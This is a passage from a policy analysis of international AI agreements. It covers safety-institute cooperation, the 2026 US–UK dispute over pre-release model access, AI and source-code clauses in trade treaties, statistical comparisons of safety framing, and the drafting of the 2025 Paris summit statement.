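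CAISI, the American institute, also kept testing models, and it worked with more companies than it had under its old name. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, according to Tanner and colleagues.

This evidence supports the continuity view on testing, but less well on the other two commitments. None of the guidance calls for institutes to notify each other of incidents, and UK AISI does not mention the thresholds for dangerous models that ministers in Seoul hoped to agree in its account of the network's plans. The institutes have become better at measuring, but their governments have not jointly decided how to respond to an alarming result.

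### The suspended deal

A clause is only useful while the agreement containing it is in effect. In December 2025, three months after signing it, the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) attributes the decision to trade talks. American officials wanted concessions on food safety rules and on agricultural and industrial goods, and the technology deal gave them leverage. A spokesman for then prime minister Keir Starmer said that such negotiations were "never straightforward".

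The two governments agreed that the deal would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on their separate trade arrangement, so Britain's institute clause depended on an unrelated dispute about farm products. The Japanese deal had no such condition and took effect when both sides signed. Its clause was therefore more secure than Britain's, although it scored lower.

The deadline for follow-up work also depended on the condition, because ministers were to convene a working group within six months of the deal becoming operative. It is unclear whether the two governments have formally resumed the deal. American companies' pledges to invest around $40 billion in Britain appeared unaffected.

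The suspension came within weeks of the network being renamed and Britain taking over as its coordinator. Both countries' institutes remained members, and by July 2026 they had completed the best-practice guidance together. The pause may still have prevented bilateral work that outsiders cannot see, but the institutes' staff did not need an operative clause to keep working on common methods. This is evidence against the text being the cause of the cooperation. If it was not the cause, a weak clause would also do less damage than critics fear.

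### The dispute over access to American models

Testing methods are of limited use without models to test, and British testers depend on American companies for most of the important models. Companies have voluntarily given UK AISI access to models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays the original report by Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

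A senior American official justified the request by saying that the companies were American, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This has some logic, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A government may therefore want its own networks repaired before copies or access spread. But a second team of testers then starts later, and may finish after the model is already on sale.

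Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. The company said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access "as quickly as possible". According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The request broke no promise in either memorandum between the two countries. The governments agreed in 2024 to jointly test a publicly accessible model, and in 2025 to improve their understanding of advanced models, but neither text gave British testers a right to see an unreleased one. The only relevant sentence is in the Pax Silica declaration, which scores zero on safety. Its signatories, including Britain, "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The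 "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June is similar. Under both, access to a model is a benefit of alliance that the supplier may delay or withdraw, rather than a condition for testing it.

The American government reversed its position within about two and a half weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, cited the Telegraph of 11 October as reporting that developers could again give the British institute early access without damaging their relations with the administration. Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a domestic duty that none of the bilateral texts includes. Britain announced its partnership with Canada two days after the Telegraph's report.

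No agreement changed during the dispute. British access stopped for at least one model and then became possible again because officials in Washington changed their minds. Access to the next model still depends on those officials and the companies. A clause requiring that the second institute receive a model by a set deadline before release would have given Britain something to invoke. No such clause appears in the published wording or official summaries of any of the eight texts, including the 2024 memorandum, which scores highest on safety testing.

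## What trade and digital economy agreements say

When Washington held up British access to new American models in 2026, Britain had no promise it could enforce. Trade treaties are easier to enforce, because a government that breaks one can usually face a complaint before a panel. Governments have included AI in these treaties since 2019, but their firm promises cover other subjects, such as data, customs duties and software. One of these promises restricts what a regulator may ask a software company to hand over, which matters for mandatory safety tests.

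### How AI entered trade treaties

The free trade agreement that China and Mauritius concluded in 2019 was the first to mention AI, according to *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, an IPS article by staff of ESCAP, the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. In June 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the first agreement with an article devoted to AI, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA). Australia and Singapore signed a similar agreement two months later, but theirs took effect first, in December 2020.

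Drafters of later agreements borrowed from earlier ones. Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found that the passage on the importance of AI in the Korea–Singapore agreement of November 2022 matches the Australia–Singapore text word for word. Britain's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand, both from February 2022, add that AI can make economies more competitive and help trade and investment. The copying further supports the displacement view's claim about precedent, because it spread the AI article, including its omissions, to new treaties.

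By November 2025 governments had concluded ten digital economy agreements, six of which were in force (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer 2025, *Digital Economy Agreements*). Seven of the ten have a provision on AI. The exceptions are the US–Japan agreement of 2019 and the EU's agreements with Singapore and Korea. The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area covers AI as one of several emerging technologies, with the detail in a binding annex, but the protocol needs 22 ratifications before it takes effect.

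The EU–Singapore agreement of May 2025 mentions AI only in a list of subjects for cooperation and in a note on data transfers. The parties promise to let data cross their borders, but each may restrict transfers for legitimate public aims, and the note gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example of such an aim. The note does not require either party to act, but it does more for safety than many articles on AI in other agreements because it protects a government that tries to make AI safe from the charge that it is blocking trade.

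Members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it sets common rules on AI, data flows, payments and cybersecurity, and should start in early 2027. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, predicted that the agreement would be the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. The safety entries for this agreement stay blank because ITU was describing a text that governments had yet to sign. If the prediction holds, the agreement will have more safety content than any earlier trade treaty.

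By contrast, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Electronic Commerce leaves out the newer subjects, including AI, and Burri and colleagues consider it narrower and weaker than the digital economy agreements. It covers 67 members, and Switzerland opened a public consultation on it in October 2026, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

Japan proposed a project in APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, to develop ideas for provisions on AI adoption in future trade agreements. It is scheduled to run from March 2026 to March 2027. The co-sponsors include the United States and China, even though they lead rival groupings elsewhere. The project's focus on adoption frames these provisions around innovation before anyone has drafted them.

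### What the AI articles promise

An AI article in a trade treaty is usually 150 to 350 words long. DEPA's is one of the shortest, in a treaty of nearly 11,000 words. Li and Tanita compared the AI provisions of five agreements and sorted their contents into recognition, frameworks and cooperation.

In the recognition passages, governments "recognize the importance" of AI or acknowledge its benefits. In the passages on frameworks, they undertake to promote ethical rules for the "trusted, safe and responsible" use of AI and to take account of international guidelines. DEPA lists explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values as principles to consider. The four later agreements drop that list and add cooperation, such as exchanging information about AI policy. None of the five agreements defines AI.

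These commitments are hard to breach because they are worded as "shall endeavour" or "shall cooperate". A government would clearly be in breach only if it did nothing at all, and its partner would have trouble proving even that.

Under the coding rule, DEPA's article scores zero on safety testing, incident reporting and frontier risk. The article uses the word "safe", but it promotes an ethical framework, which does not count as any of the three. The Australia–Singapore and Korea–Singapore articles also score zero on all three.

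Britain's agreement with Singapore comes closest to a higher score. The two governments are to cooperate on algorithmic transparency and unintended biases, exchange information on enforcement and compliance, and work together on "test-bedding". A testbed is a place to try out a product in realistic conditions, usually to get it working rather than to look for dangerous behaviour. A generous coder could give the agreement a one for testing because it mentions biases, but it would still score zero on incident reporting and frontier risk.

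The dates of these agreements weaken any conclusion about framing. Four of the five predate ChatGPT, and the fifth was signed in the month of its release. All five also predate the Bletchley summit, so their negotiators could hardly have copied clauses on frontier models from it. Later treaties are a fairer test. Singapore had already endorsed a summit text on severe AI risks when it signed a treaty with Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in September 2025. That treaty has an AI article, but according to Burri and colleagues, such articles still typically concern cooperation on ethical and governance frameworks. The treaty also confirms that governments may protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from deliberate attacks, whatever its other rules require.

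Caution explains the soft wording better than hostility to regulation does. Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, interviewed Singaporean trade negotiators and concluded that governments chose soft language deliberately, because nobody yet knew what good regulation of new technologies would look like. In 2022, the year it signed agreements with Britain and Korea, Singapore launched AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing AI systems. It therefore promoted testing at home while leaving it out of its trade treaties, as the continuity view would predict. Several of the treaties have side memoranda on AI or emerging technologies, so the treaty articles may understate what the governments agreed.

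### What the studies count

Researchers give very different totals for trade agreements that deal with AI, mainly because they count different things. Li and Tanita found five with provisions specifically on AI. ESCAP's staff, who searched for any mention, found 16 worldwide as of January 2025, about 2.5 percent of all trade agreements. Of the 14 that involve economies in Asia and the Pacific, nine have a provision focused on AI and five mention it within broader cooperation. Most of the nine refer to international frameworks without naming one. The poorest countries are almost absent, though Cambodia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates is a notable exception.

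Jones and colleagues examined 12 agreements with extensive digital rules, dated March 2018 to January 2023. Three are US-led and six are classed in the study as "Singapore-led", including two that Singapore did not sign but that follow its model. The researchers scored each agreement on 34 issues, giving zero for no provision, one for a provision that only encourages, two for a binding but vague duty, three for a specific binding duty, and four for a more extensive and detailed one. All three researchers scored the agreements separately and then reconciled their results. Fourteen of the issues emerged after the US-led agreements, and each first appeared in a treaty to which Singapore was a party. AI governance was one of these issues, and it never scored above two.

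This scale measures legal strength, so its results differ from the safety scores. Jones and colleagues give the Australia–Singapore article a two because its duty to cooperate is binding. The article gets a zero for safety testing because that duty does not cover testing.

Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined a different set of 16 agreements from ESCAP's. These bind 50 countries, and several never mention AI. They reasoned that AI depends on data, so they scored each agreement on five subjects: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, rules on where companies must keep their computers, and domestic data infrastructure. Each subject earned up to five points for the form of the provision, five for its place in the treaty and five for the strength of its wording, so an agreement could score at most 75.

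The average agreement scored 30 and the median 40. All 16 cover data flows, but only one covers domestic data infrastructure. Khorana and Mahate added up each country's scores from 2016 to 2024 and rejected the hypothesis that all countries accumulated commitments at the same pace. A small group of mostly Anglo-Pacific countries signs many agreements with binding language and reuses its own templates. Other countries join later and accept the existing terms. These findings are useful evidence about who writes data rules but weak evidence about AI safety, since an agreement could score 75 without containing the term "artificial intelligence".

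Even the data scores can depend on who assigns them. Khorana and Mahate code DEPA's provision on data flows as mere recognition, whereas Jones and colleagues code it as a specific binding duty. A one-point difference on any of these scales therefore deserves little weight.

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel asked whether soft provisions affect trade. They used the widest definition of "AI-related", with 22 types of provision ranging from customs duties on electronic transmissions to trade secrets, and counted 537 provisions in 137 agreements, about 40 percent of them non-binding. To identify the industries most likely to benefit, they calculated the share of firms in each sector that used at least one of seven AI technologies, based on a 2021 European survey.

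They then estimated a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the costs of trading between them. The model also controlled for anything that affected all of an exporter's or importer's trade in a given year, and for the existing trend in trade between each pair of countries. Deeper binding provisions were associated with about 13 percent more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and deeper non-binding provisions with about 12 percent more.

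That near-tie is a reason to take soft clauses seriously. It does not show that AI articles work, because such articles barely existed before 2020 and the measure consists mostly of rules on data, duties and intellectual property. A boost to trade is also not evidence that a soft promise on safety testing would lead to more tests. Companies have an immediate reason to use a standard that makes selling abroad easier, but usually less reason to welcome extra testing.

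### How the source-code clause works

A source-code clause bars a government from requiring a company of the other party to hand over its software's source code, or give access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Some versions also protect "algorithms", the procedures the code carries out. Jones and colleagues report criticism that this wording could conflict with laws on automated decisions, for example where a regulator needs to see why a system treats one group worse than another.

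The clause leaves companies free to show their code to anyone. Nearly all digital economy agreements also exclude government procurement, so a ministry that buys a model for its own use can normally ask to inspect the code as part of the contract. The clause applies when a government sets conditions for the whole market as a regulator.

The exceptions vary considerably. The table's scores and its readings of the exceptions come from Jones and colleagues. CPTPP is the trans-Pacific trade pact that grew out of an agreement the United States left, and RCEP is an Asia-Pacific pact that includes China.

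| Agreement | AI article | Source-code clause | Covers algorithms | What the exceptions allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, 2018 | 0 | 3 | No | Governments may require changes to code to make it lawful |
| US–Mexico–Canada, 2018 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Access for selected bodies, case by case |
| US–Japan, 2019 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Access for selected bodies, case by case |
| DEPA, 2020 | 1 | 0 | – | No clause |
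| Australia–Singapore, 2020 | 2 | 3 | No | Adds government agencies and administrative proceedings |
| Japan–UK, 2020 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Adds conformity assessment bodies |
| RCEP, 2020 | 0 | 0 | – | No clause |
| EU–UK, 2020 | 0 | 3 | No | Adds certification, competition law and users' safety online |
| Australia–UK, 2021 | 2 | 3 | No | Adds agencies, tribunals and conformity assessment bodies |
| Singapore–UK, 2022 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Adds conformity assessment bodies and checks on codes and standards |
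| New Zealand–UK, 2022 | 2 | 0 | – | No clause |
| Korea–Singapore, 2022 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Adds agencies' administrative proceedings |

Four agreements have both an AI article and a source-code clause, and in all four the source-code clause is stronger. Britain and Singapore, for example, only encourage each other to develop good AI governance, but they make detailed, binding commitments not to demand source code. The Australia–UK AI article is weaker than its wording suggests, because the parties excluded its chapter from dispute settlement.

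All twelve agreements also have general exceptions for aims such as public health and national security. The African protocol is unusual in having neither a general nor a security exception, according to Burri and colleagues. A regulator there would have to rely on any exceptions in the protocol's rules on source code.

### A safety test under the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement

The clause in Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement is one of the strictest. Suppose Canada banned the sale of any frontier model that a Canadian institute had not tested. Whether the article prevented Canada from applying that law to an American developer would depend on what the institute asked the developer for.

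Most tests for dangerous abilities consist of giving a model tasks and grading the results. The institute would need to run the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, but would not need to read any code. Article 19.16 would not apply, so Canada could make such a test compulsory.

The law would violate the article if it also required the developer to submit its training code, or the code of the filters that block dangerous requests, because the article forbids demanding an American company's source code as a condition of sale.

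A demand for the model's weights would be harder to classify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. No programmer writes them, so they are not source code in the ordinary sense. But the agreement defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. The developer could argue that the weights meet this definition, and Canada could answer that the article protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Canada has the better argument, but a cautious legislator would not rely on it.

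Canada would defend its demand for code by citing the article's exception, which lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as the code is protected from leaks. Canada could argue that each test was an examination of a specific model. Jones and colleagues read the exception more narrowly, as allowing access case by case but not rules that apply in advance. On their reading, Canada could obtain the code after an accident but could not routinely require it before release.

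Canada could also invoke the general exceptions. If it relied on the exception for protecting life and health, it would have to show that the demand was necessary, and a panel would probably ask why running the model was not enough. The security exception gives governments more freedom because each one decides for itself what its essential security requires. A law against models that help people build weapons would fit that exception better than a law against biased models.

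The same Canadian law would have a better chance under the agreement between Britain and Singapore. Its exception covers conformity assessment bodies, which check products against a standard, often before sale. A testing institute officially designated as one could ask for code in advance. The exception in the US–Japan agreement is as narrow as the North American one, but neither country can take the other to dispute settlement over it, so a breach would lead to a diplomatic protest rather than a ruling.

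For now the clause blocks little of the institutes' testing, because the British and American institutes examine models with the companies' consent. It would matter more if governments made deeper inspection compulsory. Jones and colleagues doubt that even the broader exceptions leave enough room for advance transparency rules like those in the EU's AI Act.

### Trade secrets and the case for access

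Supporters of the clause want to stop governments from using market access to extract trade secrets. Jones and colleagues name China as the most notable target and find it unsurprising that RCEP, which China signed, has no such clause. Once officials have seen a company's code, the company cannot undo that, and the officials may have links to a local competitor. People who worry mainly about catastrophic misuse also have some reason to want fewer governments holding copies of an advanced AI model's weights or training code. Each copy is another target for thieves, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

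Critics reply that a rule against industrial theft should not also restrict safety regulators. A government can protect secrets by punishing officials who leak them, and the North American exception already requires safeguards of that kind. Testing from the outside can miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare conditions, so inspectors sometimes need to look inside it. Jones and colleagues add that the exceptions cover public authorities but not academic or civil-society experts, and may not help workers or businesses that suspect an algorithm of treating them unfairly.

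New Zealand changed its policy because of such concerns. In November 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the source-code clause in CPTPP breached the Treaty of Waitangi. Māori technology experts had warned of biased assumptions in the design and training data of algorithms. New Zealand has since kept such clauses out of its trade agreements, including its 2022 treaty with Britain. That treaty still has an AI article that Jones and colleagues score as high as any other, so a government can leave out the clause and still cooperate on AI.

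Under President Biden, the United States, the clause's main sponsor, withdrew its support for banning source-code reviews in the World Trade Organization (WTO) talks, according to Li and Tanita. Burri and colleagues quote Katherine Tai, then US trade representative, who said that certain digital trade rules, including those on source code, amounted to "policy suicide". The WTO agreement has no source-code clause.

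A wider exception would probably satisfy both sides better than a strict clause or no clause. It could let an accredited testing body see code before release, under a duty of secrecy, while still barring a trade ministry from demanding the code for a local firm. Some disputes would remain. Jones and colleagues cite the trade lawyer Neha Mishra's view that exceptions give regulators some flexibility, but that arbitrators may struggle to tell a reasonable AI rule from a protectionist one.

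### The American reciprocal trade agreements

The second Trump administration has returned to digital trade through "reciprocal" agreements, in which partners make concessions while negotiating over American tariffs. The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, both dated 26 October 2025, include digital provisions. Burri and colleagues describe these as a limited selection of issues within a larger package, much narrower than the detailed digital chapter that the United States negotiated with Mexico and Canada. They do not cover the safety commitments, so those entries are blank.

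An agreement's format matters for the displacement view. Negotiators of a digital economy agreement discuss only digital subjects, and Burri and colleagues think this is why these agreements cover so many digital subjects. The negotiators don't have to give up an AI article to protect sugar farmers, for example. In a reciprocal agreement, digital rules compete for attention with tariffs and farm exports, as they did when the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain. A clause on testing models would have few supporters in such talks.

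These deals can also take effect long after they are signed. The EU struck its tariff deal with the United States in 2025 and was due to start implementing it on 1 July 2026, according to BSS's *EU to implement trade deal with US starting Wednesday* (2026). The North American agreement, which has a strict source-code clause, has been in force since 2020. Burri and colleagues expected its renegotiation, due in 2026, to show more clearly what the United States now wants from digital trade rules.

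### What the European Parliament asked for

On 20 May 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, that deals with both the AI article and the source-code clause. The resolution does not bind the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, but negotiators have reason to pay attention because the Parliament must approve most trade agreements.

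The members asked the Commission to include provisions on AI regulatory cooperation in all future digital trade agreements, to help each side understand how the other regulates. They also wanted the agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act and check that systems are safe. They asked that civil society and independent researchers have access to source code and algorithms, which goes beyond every exception in the twelve agreements. Taken literally, this request would alarm companies with trade secrets, and the resolution sets no conditions for this access.

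The Parliament came closest to addressing frontier risk when it called for "a global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks". It suggested building that floor through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's ethics framework, none of which is a body that tests models. It also wanted a smaller coalition of like-minded countries to move faster on safety standards and invest together in computing and testing capacity. It asked the World Trade Organization to set up a working group on AI, and said any electronic commerce agreement there should leave governments room to regulate.

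These requests appear in a resolution on trade competitiveness, in which members also warned that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation and investment. They noted that military uses of AI were speeding up a shift from cooperation on safety towards economic and security competition. A parliamentary trade committee prepared the resolution, which shows that such a committee can ask for safety content when it has a domestic safety law to protect. This fits the interests view better than the idea that trade officials always crowd out safety.

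On 30 October 2026 the EU and Canada finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, which the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) calls "landmark". Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) gives examples of areas where Canada keeps its freedom to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity, financial regulation and national security. AI is not among the examples.

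## Whether the framing causes the omissions

Innovation-framed texts contain fewer safety commitments than safety-framed ones. The table lists the twenty texts scored on at least one commitment, in date order. The four trade treaties count as innovation-framed because their stated purpose is trade and digital growth. A dash marks an entry whose complete wording is missing. The table omits the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization because all its entries are blank.

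| Text | Frame | Testing | Incidents | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, 2020 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia–Singapore, 2020 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UK–Singapore, 2022 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Korea–Singapore, 2022 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Safety | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety | 2 | 0 | 2 |
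| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Innovation and safety | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| US–UK safety memorandum, April 2024 | Safety | 3 | – | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | Innovation and safety | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Innovation and safety | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Rights | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
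| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | Innovation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| US–Japan technology deal, October 2025 | Innovation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US–Korea technology deal, October 2025 | Innovation | 1 | – | – |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Innovation and security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Innovation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G7 Évian growth statement, June 2026 | Innovation | – | – | 2 |
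| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UK–Canada AI security partnership, October 2026 | Security and safety | 2 | – | 2 |

For a cross-tabulation, the texts can be split into two groups by whether safety is part of their stated purpose, alone or with other aims. The rights convention belongs to neither group. A score of two, meaning a stated intention to cooperate, is a sensible dividing line for the scores.

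| Commitment | Scores two or more: safety in the purpose | Scores two or more: no safety in the purpose | Scores at least one: safety in the purpose | Scores at least one: no safety in the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 5 of 7 | 1 of 11 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 |
| Incident reporting | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Frontier risk | 4 of 7 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 11 |

Scores on testing and frontier risk follow the framing fairly closely. On incident reporting, no text in either group scores a two, so the framing can't explain why governments avoid a firm commitment, though it might explain why only some texts mention the subject.

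### Fisher's exact test

The sample is too small for the usual statistical approximations. Fisher's exact test avoids them by counting every possible arrangement of the scores. Seven texts include safety in their purpose, eleven do not, and six of the eighteen have a testing score of at least two. With these totals fixed, the test calculates the probability that chance alone would put five or more of the six high scores in the safety group.

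| | Testing score 2 or 3 | Testing score 0 or 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in the purpose | *a* = 5 | *b* = 2 | 7 |
| No safety in the purpose | *c* = 1 | *d* = 10 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | *n* = 18 |

If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability of a particular table is

P = C(*a* + *b*, *a*) × C(*c* + *d*, *c*) / C(*n*, *a* + *c*)

There are C(18, 6) = 18,564 ways to distribute six high scores among eighteen texts. In C(7, 5) × C(11, 1) = 231 of them, five high scores fall in the seven-text safety group and one falls outside it. In another C(7, 6) × C(11, 0) = 7, all six fall in the safety group. If the high scores were distributed at random, the probability of at least five falling in the safety group would therefore be (231 + 7) / 18,564, or about 0.013.

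A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction if they are no more likely than the observed one. The least likely result in that direction has no high scores in the safety group. It can happen in C(11, 6) = 462 ways, so it is more likely than the observed table. No results in that direction count, and the two-sided p-value is also 0.013. The same calculation for frontier risk gives 0.047.

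A two-sided probability of 0.013 would normally count as fairly strong evidence of an association, but this one depends on the choice of texts. The four trade treaties all predate the Bletchley summit. Without them, the table becomes 5 and 2 against 1 and 6, and the probability rises to 0.10.

The test also wrongly assumes that the texts are independent. The United States took part in twelve of the eighteen, the Japanese technology deal reuses much of the British one, and the trade treaties copy each other's AI articles. Counting the four trade treaties as one text, the two Seoul texts as one and the three technology deals as one leaves twelve. The probability is then 0.24 using the technology deals' highest testing score and 0.06 using their lowest. The eighteen are also not a random sample of all AI agreements, because governments publish only some texts and commentators write about the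 most prominent.

The test can therefore support only the claim that safety commitments and safety framing tend to appear together in well-known texts. It does not show which produces the other.

### Holding one factor fixed

The year of signature is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. All six texts in the test from October 2023 to May 2024 name safety in their purpose, and seven of the eight from 2025 and 2026 do not. A change in world politics around the start of 2025 would produce nearly the same pattern as the framing. Only the British–Canadian partnership breaks the match between date and framing, so comparing pairs of texts is more useful than another calculation.

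| Pair | What stays the same | What changes | Testing | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, 2024, and technology deal, 2025 | The two states; non-binding form | Frame, year, governing party in both countries | 3, then 2 | 2, then 1 |
| New Delhi declaration and UK–Canada partnership, 2026 | Britain and Canada; year; non-binding form | Frame, number of signatories | 1, then 2 | 0, then 2 |
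| US–UK and US–Japan technology deals, 2025 | Frame, American government, season | Partner | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Évian and AI Opportunity statements, June 2026 | Frame, month, American and Japanese participation | Occasion | – and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The second pair is the best evidence in the table for an effect of framing. India's Ministry of External Affairs listed Britain and Canada as endorsers in February 2026, and eight months later both signed a partnership with clauses on testing and frontier risk. Neither government had changed its mind about whether testing mattered. But New Delhi's endorsers included about ninety governments, many without a testing institute, while the October text concerned two institutes that already worked together. The difference in audience would explain the result just as well as the difference in title.

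In the other two same-year pairs, the scores differ even though the frame is the same. The choice of partner lowered the Japanese scores, or at least coincided with the drop, and new concern about frontier models raised the score at Évian. Agreements with an innovation frame can therefore score anywhere from zero to two on frontier risk.

A text's legal form explains little about what it omits. Four of the five binding texts score zero throughout, but the fifth, the Council of Europe convention, has the highest score of any text on incident reporting. The five differ in purpose and in which officials negotiated them.

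The host's influence is difficult to separate from the effect of framing, because the host of a summit usually chooses its title. France offers a partial comparison because it hosted both the Paris summit and the G7 meeting at Évian. The two texts score one and two on frontier risk, so a French presidency did not by itself keep the subject out. China's participation does not explain the omissions any better, because China endorsed both Bletchley, which scores two on testing, and Paris, which scores zero.

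### How the Paris text lost its safety clauses

Successive drafts are better evidence than scores because they can show a clause disappearing. The Paris summit of February 2025 left the fullest record.

Preparation began the previous year. A working group on AI governance met for seven months with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. One co-chair came from India's technology ministry and the other from France's foreign ministry. The group was to map the needs of AI governance, and its subjects included safety frameworks. The Council of the European Union (2025) records that EU ministers authorised the European Commission to negotiate the summit statements on 2 December 2024.

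A draft closing statement was circulating by 13 December. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024), a report for MLex, describes plans for a new global forum on AI governance, to which the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes would all have contributed.

An early draft, possibly the same one, also promised to monitor progress on the pledges companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes the wording as "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". The final statement has only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", and the drafters also removed a reference to the work of the safety-institute network. The monitoring promise would probably have raised the Paris score on frontier risk from one to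 two, because governments would have committed to checking the companies' progress on severe risks.

The promise was already missing from a draft dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, printed in full in *Leaked*. The draft contained the weaker sentence and, like the final statement, omitted the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, complained that it had nothing concrete on government testing. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a governance think tank, called the planned observatory on AI's energy use an important step but wanted stronger protection against systemic risks.

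European officials then had little time to change the text. EU delegates discussed it by video on 31 January, the day Austria sent written comments, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Commission submitted a final version on 4 February. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February differs from the leak in two places. It replaces a sentence that took note of discussions in other forums with one on mapping AI governance, the working group's task, and it adds the footnote on civil uses.

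The safety clauses therefore disappeared between the early draft and 30 January, well before leaders arrived. In his essay for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh relays the Times report that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations, and Torchio lists the same three objections. The leaked draft did not refer to existential risk, so meeting that condition would not have required a cut by then. Both the leaked draft and the final statement, which the United States did not sign, mentioned the UN and the environment.

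American pressure could still have influenced the text before the leaked draft. The Trump administration took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on that draft, and the president's team could have made its wishes known even earlier. A dated copy of the early draft would help show when the monitoring promise was cut. If the promise survived until late January, a late intervention would be more likely, while a cut in December would point towards the French organisers or another delegation.

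The French had their own reasons for the omissions. Transformer reports that the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. An organiser with that opinion had little reason to keep a promise to monitor safeguards against such risks, whatever the Americans wanted. The summit programme is consistent with this, since it left out any follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

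### Why the United States and Britain refused

JD Vance spoke on 11 February, the summit's second day, days after the statement's wording was settled. His speech (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025) therefore shows what the American government wanted, but it did not cause what the drafters wrote. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world standard and the United States the partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

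Vance asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. The laws he criticised by name included the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Neither requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Someone could share all of his complaints about those laws and still accept a clause on testing models for bioweapons risks, though the speech gave little sign that the administration wanted one.

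Accounts of the American refusal to sign also focus on subjects other than safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the refusal to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. A source close to the organisers told the news site PYMNTS that the organisers had expected the Americans not to sign. If so, at least by the end, they had little reason to remove safety language to win an American signature.

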